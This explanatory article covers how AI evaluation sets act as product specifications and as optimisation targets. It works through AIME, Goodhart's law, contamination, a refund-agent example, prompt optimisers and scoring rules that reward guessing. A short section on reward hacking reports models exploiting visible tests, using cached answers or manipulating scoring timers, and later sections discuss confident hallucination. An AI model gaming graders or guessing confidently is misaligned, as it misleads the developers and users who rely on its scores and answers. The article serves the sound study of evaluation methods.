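# Evaluation sets as product specifications and optimisation targets

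## What an evaluation set is and how it can steer a model

An evaluation set, or eval, is a collection of tasks for an AI system, with a grader for each task and a rule that combines the grades into a score. The grader, which judges the answer, can be a program, a suite of software tests, a person or another AI model. An eval that many developers use to compare their systems is called a benchmark. Most evals today test large language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting text. Developers consult the scores while they build a model, and buyers consult them when they choose one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that regulators may also consult them to judge whether a system is ready for use.

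Evals also shape the models they measure. An eval can serve as a specification, which states what a system must do, or as an optimisation target, whose score developers or a training algorithm try to raise. Often one dataset serves as both, and a high score then partly reflects how much effort went into raising it.

### A small eval, taken apart

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, is one of the smallest benchmarks in wide use. The 2025 edition has two papers of 15 problems each, for a total of 30 tasks. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade by exact match, as *USA* (2026) notes. The usual combining rule is to take the share of problems the model gets right and average it over repeated attempts, because its answers vary from run to run.

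Each of these parts is a decision about what the system should do. Contest problems with known answers leave out conjecturing, explaining an idea, and working through a problem with someone who asks follow-up questions. The grader checks only the final number, so a model that guesses correctly from a pattern in small cases gets the same mark as one that could prove the result.

The need to grade answers can change the tasks themselves. *RIMO* (2025) rewrote olympiad problems so that each had a single integer answer. For example, a problem that asks for a proof that several circles pass through one point might become a question about how many points the circles have in common. The paper maintains that the rewritten problems keep their logical core and difficulty. That may be true for a solver who works out a proof, but a solver can also get the mark by guessing "one".

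*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes this as a general tendency, saying that benchmarks "often drift toward what is easiest to grade". The paper comes from the team behind MathArena, a platform at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on mathematics. The team's results show how much a benchmark can miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026. The team also altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed the error or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, the next-best model 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%. AIME could not have tested for this, because every AIME problem has an answer.

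The choice of combining rule also determines how consistently a model must succeed, even if the tasks and grader stay the same. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. Over three attempts, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends the "at least once" rule for tools where one good result is enough, and the "every time" rule where customers need consistency.

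Mistakes in a grader also become part of the specification. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Tuning a model against this version would have taught it to print more decimal places. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive software wrapper around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

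### Why a specification becomes a target

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also published prose specifications of how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) turned statements from those documents into test prompts and used another model as the judge. Such tests are useful because, as Anthropic observes, two engineers can read the same requirement and disagree about the edge cases. A set of tests resolves the disagreement by fixing one reading, but it doesn't cover cases that nobody thought to include.

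Those unwritten cases start to matter once someone works to raise the score. Anthropic gives the example of web search, where testing only questions that a model should search for may produce a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore wrote tests for questions that need a search, such as one about the weather, and for questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

The tests easily turn into a target. Writing the tasks and the grader takes most of the work. Once they exist, a team can score every new version with little extra effort, and it has already agreed that the score describes success. Anthropic recommends using tests as a target deliberately, by writing the eval before the agent can pass it and then improving the agent until it does. This makes sense because a specification is useful only if someone tries to meet it.

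The score is only a measurable proxy for the quality people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes two gaps. The stated objective captures only part of what the developer intends, and training doesn't fully achieve even that objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite. A model can therefore fall short of an eval that is itself a poor statement of the goal.

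### How a score changes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions by doing the same prediction task on prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

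Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report how much training went into each stage for models whose data and code are all public. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They then used supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. For the largest model, the stages before supervised fine-tuning took about 47 days and the remaining stages took about nine.

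Test scores can influence this process in several ways. The least direct is when developers build several models or try several recipes and keep whichever scores best. The test questions are not used to update the weights. The Olmo team assembled a suite of benchmarks for this purpose, so that it could use cheap trial models to make decisions about the expensive one.

*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, illustrates such comparisons. It starts from a standard algorithm that scored 30% on AIME 2024 and adds changes one at a time, which raised the score to 36, 38, 41, 42 and finally 50%. The test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and three of the five steps are smaller than that. The team averaged the scores over 32 runs, which removes most of the random variation between attempts, but the results still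 depend on which 30 problems the contest happened to contain.

A more direct route is to choose or write training data that resembles the test. The DAPO team gathered 17,000 mathematics problems and, "inspired by AIME", converted every answer to an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c. The team used integers because a program can check them without errors, but the change also made the training problems look more like AIME's. *Re²* (2026) describes a later method that uses the same training set, with AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 among the tests. Developers can also select pretraining documents that resemble benchmark questions.

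*Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examined how much this kind of preparation matters by comparing 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model received the same extra practice on multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, the newer models' lead disappeared. When only older models received the practice, they beat the same models without it by a margin similar to that lead.

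This is strong evidence that the newer models' apparent advantage came largely from preparation for the type of task. That doesn't make the preparation improper, and the three researchers say explicitly that it is not cheating. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares it to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one hasn't. A buyer who needs a model for exactly that type of task may be happy with the one that was prepared for it.

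Training on the test's own items is even more direct. Researchers agree that nobody should do this, but it can happen by accident because pretraining text and many tests both come from the web. Careful developers check for overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The last two searches are necessary because a filter that only matches strings misses paraphrased test questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) recounts.

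The most direct way to steer a model with a test is to use the test's grader as the training reward. DAPO gives an answer +1 if it matches the known integer and −1 if it doesn't, with an extra penalty for excessive length. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since a fixed rule judges the answers instead of a model trained to imitate human preferences. Training can use the test's standard of judgement without using its problems, and DAPO took its problems from a separate collection. This method also applies far more optimisation pressure than choosing between training recipes, where a developer looks at a handful of scores. DAPO graded 16 answers to each of 512 problems, or 8,192 answers, in every round of training.

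### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is credited to Strathern (1997) by *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018). Neither version specifies how the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates all of them with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

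- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6′3″.
- **Extremal:** the proxy reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** someone changes one quantity and expects the other to follow, when nothing connects them in that direction. Practising basketball won't make anyone taller.
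- **Adversarial:** people with aims of their own learn what the measure is and exploit it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The regressional case permits an exact calculation. Write the measured score as M = G + ε, where G is true quality and ε is measurement error, both counted from the average of all the versions a team has built. Suppose G and ε are independent and vary equally, and one version scores 8 points above average. Those 8 points are the sum of quality and luck, and nothing in the score favours one explanation over the other. The best estimate is that each contributed half, so the version is expected to be only 4 points better than average. When both quantities follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the general formula is

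$$E[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

With equal variances, the expected advantage is 8 × ½ = 4 points. It falls to 1.6 points if the standard deviation of the error is twice that of quality, and rises to 6.4 if it is half.

The version with the highest score is still the best one to pick, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* stresses, but its score overestimates its quality. A second test with independent errors corrects the estimate. On that test, the winner should score about 4 points above average, half its original lead, even though nobody has cheated and no test question has leaked.

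This mild result depends on how likely very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when the gap between measure and goal has a long-tailed distribution, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, pushing the measure far enough can become useless for the goal or harmful to it. A grader that gives full marks to some odd kind of nonsense makes this sort of error. A developer comparing six recipes will probably never come across it, but an algorithm that grades thousands of answers a round may well do so.

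The route also affects which mechanisms are possible. Training on the test's items can produce the causal failure, because it raises the score but may not improve the skill, whereas choosing between finished models can't, because it doesn't change any of them. A disappointing result alone rarely shows which mechanism caused it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the four types as candidate explanations, each of which needs evidence of its own mechanism and not just a symptom.

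### Contamination, overfitting, reward hacking and saturation

Discussions of untrustworthy scores often run four different things together.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, whether or not it changed the score. It is hard to rule out, and Ulurmak and Kurban advise reading "no contamination detected" as meaning only that one particular method could not find any. When contamination does affect scores, it can badly mislead researchers. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which a contaminated model improved as much from spurious rewards, which don't track whether an answer is correct, as from real ones.

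Overfitting to a test means making gains on it that don't carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Contamination can cause this, and so can repeatedly consulting the same test while making decisions, even when the training data is clean. The natural check is to build a new test like the old one. The company Scale AI did this for GSM8K by writing GSM1K, which has problems of matching style and difficulty. Some leading models did about equally well on both tests, while certain models in the Phi and Mistral families did noticeably worse on GSM1K.

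Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The evaluation organisation METR has reported models that exploited visible test cases, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that scored them. New tasks expose overfitting but may not expose a hack, because a trick that works on the old tasks will often work on new ones scored by the same grader. Finding the hack takes a different grader or a person who reads what the model did.

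A test is saturated when the top scores are so close together, or so near the maximum, that it no longer separates systems. One study that Ulurmak and Kurban review found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. This can happen because models have improved. AIME 2026 is saturated at the top, and GPT-5.5 also scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full written proofs and where people reviewed all the grades. A year earlier, the best model available before that year's olympiad had scored just under 5%. The skill looks real, and AIME has become too easy to rank the strongest models, though *Beyond Benchmarks* still recommends it for smaller ones.

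### What to ask of a score

When an eval has served as both specification and target, four things are worth establishing: what it specified, what it omitted, how its score influenced the model, and what an independent check showed. For DAPO, the first three are easy to establish. The eval specified integer answers to contest problems and omitted the reasoning behind them. Its score influenced the model through comparisons between recipes, training data made to resemble the test, and a right-or-wrong reward.

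Independent checks are scarcer and harder to interpret. AIME could provide one because it sets new problems every year. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter version of its R1 model, a few weeks before students sat AIME 2025. Ettinger and colleagues report that this model scores 70.3% on AIME 2024 and 56.3% on AIME 2025, a fall of about four problems out of 30. But all ten models in their comparison do worse on the 2025 problems, including their own Olmo 3.1, which came out long after both contests and loses only 2.5 points. The 2025 problems may have been harder, the 2024 problems may have leaked into training data, or developers may have picked model versions that happened to suit the 2024 set. Comparing contestants' results from the two years would help test the first explanation, and searching the training data would help test the second.

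## Writing a product's requirements as tests: a customer-service agent

A product requirements document (PRD) describes what a product manager wants a team to build. It normally covers who will use the product, what they will do with it, how it should handle unusual cases and what it must achieve before release. Engineers build from the document and testers check the result against it, which works as long as each requirement is precise enough to check. Testers can check "The refund button appears only on paid orders", but "The assistant handles refunds fairly" is too vague, and a company that wants a language model to answer its customers will probably begin with many requirements like that.

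During 2025, people who build such products began to argue that evals should replace the product requirements document (PRD). Lenny's Newsletter's *Why experts writing AI evals is creating the fastest-growing companies in history*, the page for a podcast episode from that September, calls evals "the new PRDs". The guest was Brendan Foody, head of Mercor, a company that hires experts to write evals for AI labs. *lessons from brendan foody* quotes him as saying that if the model is the product, "the eval is the product requirement document". In 2026 the phrase became a headline, *Evals are the new PRD*, first for Bhatawdekar (2026) on the blog of the eval-software company Braintrust, and then for Mind the Product (2026), which was addressing product managers. Mercor and Braintrust both profit when companies write more evals, so their enthusiasm explains where the slogan came from but is weak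 evidence that it's right.

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the more modest claim that evals resemble requirements documents because they make vague goals explicit. OpenAI advises a company to form a small team of technical staff and domain experts. The team describes the system's purpose in plain words, then collects dozens of example inputs, each paired with the output it wants. OpenAI also warns that some qualities are difficult or impossible to measure.

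Anthropic's January 2026 guide to agent evals argues that writing evals early forces a team to specify what success means. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, was at first developed without them, using feedback from employees and outside users. Its developers later added evals for narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, then for more complex ones such as over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the job needs.

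### From "handle refunds fairly" to a set of tasks

Suppose a homeware shop wants an agent to answer refund requests. Its written policy allows refunds on unused goods "within 30 days". The agent may pay out up to $100, and larger claims go to a human colleague. A first set of tasks might look like this:

| The customer's situation | Reference outcome |
|---|---|
| Unused $40 lamp, delivered 12 days ago | Refund of $40 |
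| The same lamp, delivered 75 days ago | No refund, with the reason explained |
| $260 chair that arrived broken | No payment by the agent; a colleague takes over |
| Caller gives somebody else's order number | No refund and no details of the order |
| Unused $35 kettle, ordered 34 days ago, delivered 25 days ago | ? |

In each task, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent can use a copy of the shop's order system. When the conversation ends, a program checks what the agent did in that system, because an agent can tell a customer that a refund is on its way without having issued it. Tone and clarity need a different grader, usually a model with a rubric (a list of criteria for judging an open-ended answer, like those that physicians wrote for the medical benchmark HealthBench). In Anthropic's sketch of a refund eval, programs check that the agent verified the customer's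 identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, and a rubric covers empathy and whether the agent explained the resolution clearly.

The kettle is the hard case. One engineer counts 30 days from the order and would refuse the refund. Another thinks a fair policy gives people 30 days with the goods, and would grant it. They could work together for months without discovering that they disagree, but the task can't run until somebody replaces that question mark. The shop's owner decides that the count starts at delivery, so the team enters a refund of $35.

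The written policy has to change as well. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and that the agent's instructions cover everything the grader checks. An agent that reads only "within 30 days" might fail the kettle task despite following the policy as written, so the team adds "of delivery". The shop still needs a written policy, and the test helped to correct it. Counting from delivery doesn't settle what to do when a parcel arrived on time and then sat at a collection point for nine days while the customer was away.

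Details this small also affect published scores. *τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), audits of τ-bench and related benchmarks found that small ambiguities in the policy or the success criteria can change whether an agent passes.

### A test set in which everyone deserves a refund

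Complaints are a natural source of tasks, but they come mostly from customers whom the agent wrongly refused, since customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain. Suppose a shop builds its test set from 20 of these wrongly refused customers. Each time the agent refuses one, an engineer softens the prompt (the standing instructions that the agent reads before every conversation). The score climbs to 100%, but by then the prompt amounts to an order to refund anyone who asks. This doesn't lower the score because the test set contains no customers who should be refused.

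If the team adds 20 tasks in which no refund is due, the same agent drops to 50%. Matching the mix to real traffic would be less revealing, because if 80% of actual requests are justified, an agent that refunds everyone scores 80%, which might look decent for a first version. It's safer to report separate scores for customers who should get a refund and customers who shouldn't. The owner can then decide how many undeserved refunds are worth paying to avoid turning away one customer with a valid claim.

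The published benchmark τ-bench has suffered from the opposite fault. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. The grader compares the final state of the database with the expected state. In the tasks that the agent passed, which include a request to cancel and refund a flight, the expected state is the same as the initial one. A grader for refusals should therefore also check what the agent told the customer. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, mixes tasks that the agent must refuse with tasks that it must carry out. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that τ²-bench requires certain statements to be true as well as the database to be correct.

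An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. *CXBench* (2026) uses 120 tasks from fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare to detect agents that succeed while skipping a required step. In the shop, an agent that pays $40 for the lamp without verifying the customer's identity would pass a grader that checks only the payment, but it might later pay a thief. Anthropic warns against overcorrecting, because graders that require an exact sequence of actions fail agents that find a valid method the test's author hadn't thought of. The shop can require an identity check before any payment and leave the other steps up to the agent.

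### Where the analogy with software tests breaks

Programmers have long practised test-driven development, in which they write a test that fails, add just enough code to make it pass, and then tidy the code while the test keeps passing. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) models its method on this "red-green-refactor" cycle. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* points out that machine-learning practitioners have similarly built systems against validation and test sets for decades.

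Haldar, in *Plato's Cave of AI Agent Evals*, imagines an extreme case in which a client and a builder never speak and exchange only a benchmark. If the client wants different behaviour, they add examples. Haldar concedes that a fixed dataset can't always capture a business problem, and an experiment from September 2026 suggests how much builders may need from the client. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, asked AI systems to build complete customer-service agents from a company's records, its existing code and a client who held the requirements. They then tested the agents on simulated users held back from the builders. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of those conversations. The builders communicated almost nothing to the client, but this was only part of the problem, because they also read the records superficially and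 shipped the first design that ran.

*Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that test-driven development assumes deterministic behaviour, fixed requirements and a plain pass or fail. A conventional program that calculates a refund gives the same answer every time, so one pass is enough, but an agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. If the shop's agent gets a request right on 75% of attempts, it has a 42% chance of getting it right three times in a row. *τ-bench* introduced this measure for customer service as pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts. To have a 95% chance of three successes in a row, the agent would need to succeed on 98.3% of single attempts.

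Two agents with the same average can differ a good deal in consistency. The 42% figure assumes that every task has a 75% chance of success. Suppose instead that half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 50% of the time. The average is still 75%, but the chance of succeeding on all three attempts is 100% for the first half and 12.5% for the second, or 56% overall. The shop can rely on this agent for some requests and knows which ones still need work.

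The number of tasks matters too when the requirement is a rate, such as fewer than 5% of outputs being defective. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (Yan, 2025) gives an example in which a team finds defects in 3% of 200 outputs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the team can't conclude that it has met the requirement. If it finds the same 3% in 400 outputs, the upper end falls to 4.7%, and the team can conclude that it has met the requirement. The team also has to choose the threshold. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) calls the pass rate a product decision that depends on which failures a company will tolerate, whereas programmers normally expect ordinary unit tests to pass every time.

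Graders make mistakes as well. The database check is fairly reliable, but people disagree about whether an agent explained a refusal clearly. Yan often sees agreement between human graders as low as 0.2 to 0.3 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People who have looked at hundreds of samples can miss half the defects. Yan suggests testing model graders like any other model, by adjusting the grader's prompt on 75% of the examples people have labelled and then checking it on the other 25%.

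Sometimes an agent fails a test because it did something the test's author hadn't considered. In a τ²-bench task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, though Anthropic judged its solution better for the user. The airline might have disagreed. If a shop's agent finds a loophole in the returns policy, the shop has to decide whether the agent should put the customer's interests or the shop's first, and its tests may not cover that choice.

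Passing every test doesn't guarantee a good product either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, after internal tests found that lower effort meant slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users said they would rather wait, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. The tests may have measured intelligence and waiting time correctly, but they couldn't establish which one users valued more.

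The other decision was an instruction limiting Claude Code to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing, so it shipped the instruction on 16 April. After users reported worse results, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Concision was among the first qualities the team wrote evals for, but the evals it ran before release didn't detect the harm to coding quality.

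### Tests that graduate

Anthropic distinguishes capability evals from regression evals. A capability eval measures what the agent can do, and it should start with a low pass rate so that there is room to improve. A regression eval checks whether the agent can still do what it did before. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a fall means that something has broken.

A capability task can later become a regression task. Suppose a customer buys a set of four chairs, one arrives broken, and the customer wants to keep the other three. At first the agent handles such partial refunds correctly in perhaps 20% of attempts. The team improves the prompt and adds a tool that splits an order into items, which raises the rate to 97%. The team can now learn little from these tasks about how to improve the agent further, so they "graduate", in Anthropic's word, to the regression suite, which runs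 continuously. The team then writes harder capability tasks, perhaps about customers who paid partly with a gift card.

Capability evals also let a company plan ahead. Anthropic often builds features that work only moderately well and bets that models will improve within a few months. When a new model comes out, the company can run the capability suite to see which of these features now work well. A regression suite is also useful then, because the new model may handle difficult refunds better but easy ones worse.

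### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

The engineers in these examples edit the prompt by hand, but a prompt optimiser can do it for them. It rewrites the instructions, runs the eval and keeps the versions that score well, without changing the model's weights. DSPy, a software framework, treats an AI system as a program made up of language-model calls and optimises the prompts for those calls.

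*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that uses the grader's comments as well as its scores. For the shop, it would run the current prompt on a few training cases and give another language model the conversations, the scores and written feedback such as "refused, although the kettle arrived 25 days ago". That model proposes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better on the same cases, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation case, so that the search doesn't keep revising one early success. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best validation average.

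This can work very well. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average test score over six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the score rose from 38% to 69%. But a GEPA variant that also merges prompts lowered the score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 36.9% to 28.2% on a test of following instructions.

An optimiser that reads 40 refund cases can write their answers into the prompt. An instruction such as "Order 1182 gets a refund" helps only with order 1182. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured how well gains from prompt optimisation carry over to new tasks. They applied GEPA to a research agent running on GPT-5.4, using 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, then tested it on 500 tasks about topics in neither set. The reward ranged from 0 to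 1 and depended on giving a correct answer with sources that supported it. It rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on the 500 new tasks.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the best of seven prompts on only 24 tasks with a noisy grader, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key to training questions, but this did not explain the gap, because the prompt's gain on those same questions was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The improvement was real but about 40% as large as the validation score suggested. Two further runs of the optimiser also produced gains on the held-out tasks, of 0.130 and 0.112.

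The kind of feedback mattered more than the precision of the scores. When Lumer and colleagues replaced comments on each aspect of a citation with a single number, the held-out result went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. They ran each version only twice, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the result gives the shop a reason to grade identity checks, amounts and explanations separately, so that an optimiser or an engineer can tell what needs fixing.

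Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a similar but smaller gap with another optimiser. Over 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on held-out tests. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of those runs, but test accuracy fell in three of the 12. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 95.3% when they gave the optimiser the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when they withheld them.

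They also tracked individual questions. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, one set of runs fixed 31 answers and broke 23, but an average would show only the net gain of eight. For the shop, some of those 23 would mean customers getting wrong answers to questions the agent used to answer correctly. A regression suite exists to catch these failures.

The shop should therefore divide its cases into a development set, which engineers and optimisers may read, and a held-out set that they consult rarely. It should keep all cases of the same type of situation in the same set. If versions of the late-kettle case appear in both, a rule that fits only late kettles will seem to work more generally. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimised prompt can do well on held-out cases from the same source and still get worse on harder or slightly different tasks, so even a shop that splits its cases carefully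 will need new ones if it starts selling mattresses.

Optimisation can also turn tests back into written rules. Lumer and colleagues deleted the answer key from the winning prompt and kept only its general rules, such as attaching one claim to each citation. On 100 held-out tasks, the shortened prompt kept 0.047 of a total gain of 0.083, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The shop's equivalent would be a page of rules about delivery dates, damaged goods and payment limits, which a product manager could read and correct like any other requirements document.

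### Requirements that nobody could list in advance

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no". They argue that language models can fail in too many ways to predict, so a team that writes its evals first will spend time measuring problems that never occur. They recommend starting with error analysis, in which the team reads records of real conversations, notes what went wrong, and groups and counts the failures. The team then writes evaluators for the failures that matter. They make an exception for constraints known in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor.

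Husain had seen the problem at Rechat, a company whose AI assistant, Lucy, helps estate agents. The team made early progress by editing the prompt, but this stalled because each fix caused new failures and the prompt grew long and unwieldy. The team built up hundreds of small tests and kept changing them as users exposed new faults. One checks that Lucy never shows a user the internal ID of a customer record, a rule that few people would think to include in a requirements document.

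*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed developers grading model outputs and found that grading changed their criteria, an effect it calls criteria drift. Even a team that foresaw every situation might not know what it wanted until it saw the answers. The shop's owner may believe that a polite refusal is enough, then read 30 of them and realise that every one should have offered an exchange.

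However, Husain's advice concerns only where test cases come from. tianpan.co's *Your Eval Suite Is the Product Spec You Refused to Write* (2026) argues that error analysis is the better way to find failures, and that the resulting test set still defines the product. For example, by reading the refund agent's conversations, the shop may learn that people who received a lamp as a gift ask for refunds and have no order number. Reading them won't determine whether the shop should pay these people, or whether it should pay the person who bought the lamp. Somebody has to decide, and the new test records the decision. After a year, the test set contains many such decisions, most of which nobody would have thought to make at the start.

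The two camps differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. OpenAI tells companies to review 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and classify the errors. Anthropic suggests beginning with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, which is close to what Husain recommends. They still disagree about features that don't exist yet, which have no failures to read. The $100 limit and the identity check are known constraints, so the shop can test them before launch under either approach. Tests for gift recipients can wait until such cases appear.

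Research offers little help in choosing between the two orders of work. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that requirements and maintenance receive less attention than architecture and testing, and that few studies document how experience in operation leads to validated changes in earlier stages of development. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* sets out a protocol for comparing test-first teams with teams that start from a prompt. Until someone runs such comparisons at scale, the case for either order rests mainly on practitioners' experience.

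A record of decisions also needs updating when the company changes those decisions. If the shop extends its returns period to 90 days, the customer whose lamp arrived 75 days ago is now owed $40. Until somebody changes the reference outcome, any agent that pays the $40 will still fail the old test, and an optimiser will keep training the agent to refuse.

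## Scoring rules that reward guessing: benchmarks and hallucination

Many public benchmarks contain a policy on what a model should do when it doesn't know the answer, though nobody seems to have chosen that policy. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a developer who wants a higher score has a reason to prefer models that guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring rules that reward guessing are a main reason why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates, in July, June and January, when the correct date is in autumn.

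### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing would add about three correct answers and 997 false ones, and the false ones would score the same as abstentions.

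Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. Under right-or-wrong scoring, both models would have a higher expected score if they answered.

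A penalty for errors discourages guessing only if abstaining is penalised less than a wrong answer. DAPO's reward gives "I don't know" the same −1 as a wrong number, so the model scores at least as well by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do well whatever the penalty is. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will do better on some tests and one that often guesses will do better on others, and neither can adjust to the test it is given. Exams for people have long penalised wrong answers. The American SAT did so for years, and India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, is another example.

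### How common the rule is

The team examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. On one of these, the coding benchmark SWE-bench, an agent that admits it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

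Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but OpenAI and Google report results on many of them when they release models. Some less prominent tests do count "can't tell" as a correct answer. For example, a test of social bias includes a question about which of two people planted a bomb, where the only information given about them is their religion, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much. They contrast hallucination with the habit of beginning too many replies with "Certainly", which one test can fix because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other benchmarks. A model that learns to abstain, however, loses points on almost every other benchmark its developer reports.

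### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, but people often quote only the accuracy.

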